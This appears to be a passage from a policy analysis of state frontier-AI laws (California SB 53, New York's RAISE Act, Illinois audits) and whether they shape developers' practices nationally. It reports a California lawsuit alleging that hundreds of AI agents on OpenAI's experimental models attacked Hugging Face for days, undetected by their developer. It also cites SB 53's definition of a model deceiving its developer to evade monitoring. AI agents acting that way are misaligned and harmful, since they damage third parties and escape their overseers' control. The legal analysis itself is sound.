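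According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, hundreds of agents running on OpenAI's experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for about two and a half days in July 2026. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. The state calls this attack, the main one of at least 80 cyber incidents it counts, "entirely foreseeable." CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling state investigations.

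The state's announcement, in the California Attorney General's *Consumer Protection*, bases the complaint on public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that endangers the community, and on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. The complaint's title page cites those two laws and not SB 53. An SB 53 violation could still support a claim of unlawful business practice, but the state can win without proving such a violation.

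SB 53's definitions suggest why the state might prefer older law. An attack on another company's computers is a "critical safety incident" only if a loss of control causes death or bodily injury, harm from a catastrophic risk reaches the threshold of more than 50 people or $1 billion, or the model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. OpenAI could argue that an attack lasting two and a half days met none of these definitions and that it had nothing to report.

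The remedies differ as well. SB 53 allows civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In the nuisance case, California is seeking an injunction and abatement, meaning an order to remove the danger. A court could require OpenAI to isolate its test systems better or to monitor every experiment. Either requirement would change how the company develops the models that its customers in every state use.

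The case is only weeks old and these are allegations, but it repeats a pattern from hiring, where the strongest documented pressure on a vendor came from discrimination law rather than a rule written for AI. Older laws also let more states take part. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers from the company after the attack. Pennsylvania, which joined the group, isn't one of the three states whose laws are compared here.

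If OpenAI changes its test procedures in 2027, it will be hard to attribute the change to a particular law, because the suit, the RAISE Act, demands from other states and embarrassment over the attack would all be plausible reasons.

### Have these laws already set a national standard?

Several writers think state rules for frontier models have become national standards, or soon will. Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in mid-2026 that the three states had "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard". In April, Axios' *California cements its role as the national testing ground for AI rules* said AI companies were likely to treat California's rules as a national standard, but it covered the state's AI rules in general, including new standards for companies that sell to the state government, and didn't mention SB 53. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expected many developers to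 follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as it says global companies did with the EU's privacy law.

None of the three offers evidence of what developers have done, and Frankenreiter's results make privacy law a poor comparison. Lily Li, a lawyer who advises technology companies, makes the better argument in *In The Vacuum Of Federal Legislation, California Sets National AI Policy*. She argues that the largest developers train and run their systems at scale, so separate systems for each state make little sense. That holds for a model's training and central safety tests, but much less for the features and settings that users see.

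Li also thinks California's laws influence companies because many of those laws let individuals sue. But under SB 53, only the attorney general can seek penalties over a framework or an incident report, although employees can sue a developer that retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

The forecast of a national standard is therefore quite convincing for documents, since a large developer will almost certainly have one main framework that people in all 50 states can read. The forecast is weaker for the models themselves, because a company can satisfy SB 53 by describing tests it already ran and thresholds it already used. It could even make a threshold less protective, provided it published the change within 30 days and gave a reason.

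Illinois's audit might make the documents more accurate, but it has a similar limit. The auditor checks whether the developer has followed the law's framework requirements, which don't set a safety standard for the model. A developer could pass by promising little, even though one that made stricter promises might have to publish a list of deviations. An earlier version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gave auditors access to unredacted material but let the developer stop them from taking notes or making copies. If the final law does the same, the audit's usefulness will depend largely on how persistently auditors question the developer.

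As in hiring, a yearly audit may go out of date quickly, because frontier developers release new models several times a year. A report published in March might describe safeguards on a model that the developer replaced in April.

The frontier laws could also suffer the fate of Colorado's 2024 act. New York repealed and replaced its first version before it took effect, and Illinois has put off its frameworks and audits until 2028, which gives opponents time to seek changes. The federal proposal from Obernolte and Trahan also threatens these laws more than it threatens most hiring rules, because it would block state laws aimed at the development of AI models.

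Repeal would probably affect the audit requirement most, because no other state's law would require an audit if Illinois dropped it. California and New York would still require frameworks, and developers would probably keep some version of them without any law, as they did before 2026. Once developers start paying auditors, though, those auditors will have a reason to defend the requirement, as New York City's auditors did.

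### What would show an effect on the models?

The best evidence of a state law's national effect would be a change in training, testing or security that applies to users everywhere, that the developer publicly attributes to the law, and that neither the EU nor an earlier promise required. For example, a developer might postpone a release nationwide because an assessment required by its SB 53 framework found a problem. The developer would also have to show that it wouldn't have run the same assessment under its older policy.

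Small details in the state laws could help to identify the cause of a developer's change, as they do with New York City's audits. Illinois requires the summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, and California requires developers to justify any material change to a framework within 30 days. A developer that started doing either just after the duty took effect was probably responding to that state, though both are changes to paperwork.

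Developers that had no framework before 2025 are better evidence of SB 53's effect than the leaders. If one of them hired a safety team, began testing whether its models could help users with weapons, and delayed a model because of the results, SB 53 would be a plausible cause. Researchers could compare it with a similar developer outside the reach of all three states and the EU, though there may be few of those.

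From 2028, Illinois's audit reports will allow comparisons over time. An auditor might find that a company had not secured an unreleased model as its framework promised. If the next year's report found the problem fixed, the audit would have changed the company's security for every user. If the company had instead removed the promise, its framework would be more accurate, but the model would be no safer.

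Some developer behavior could also be clear evidence against an effect. A developer might offer the same model with weaker safeguards in states without a law, or keep its most capable models for internal use to avoid publishing transparency reports. Frameworks might also become shorter and vaguer after 2026, as lawyers remove promises that an attorney general could enforce. Anyone can check for such changes by comparing the published versions, since a large developer has to post every material change.
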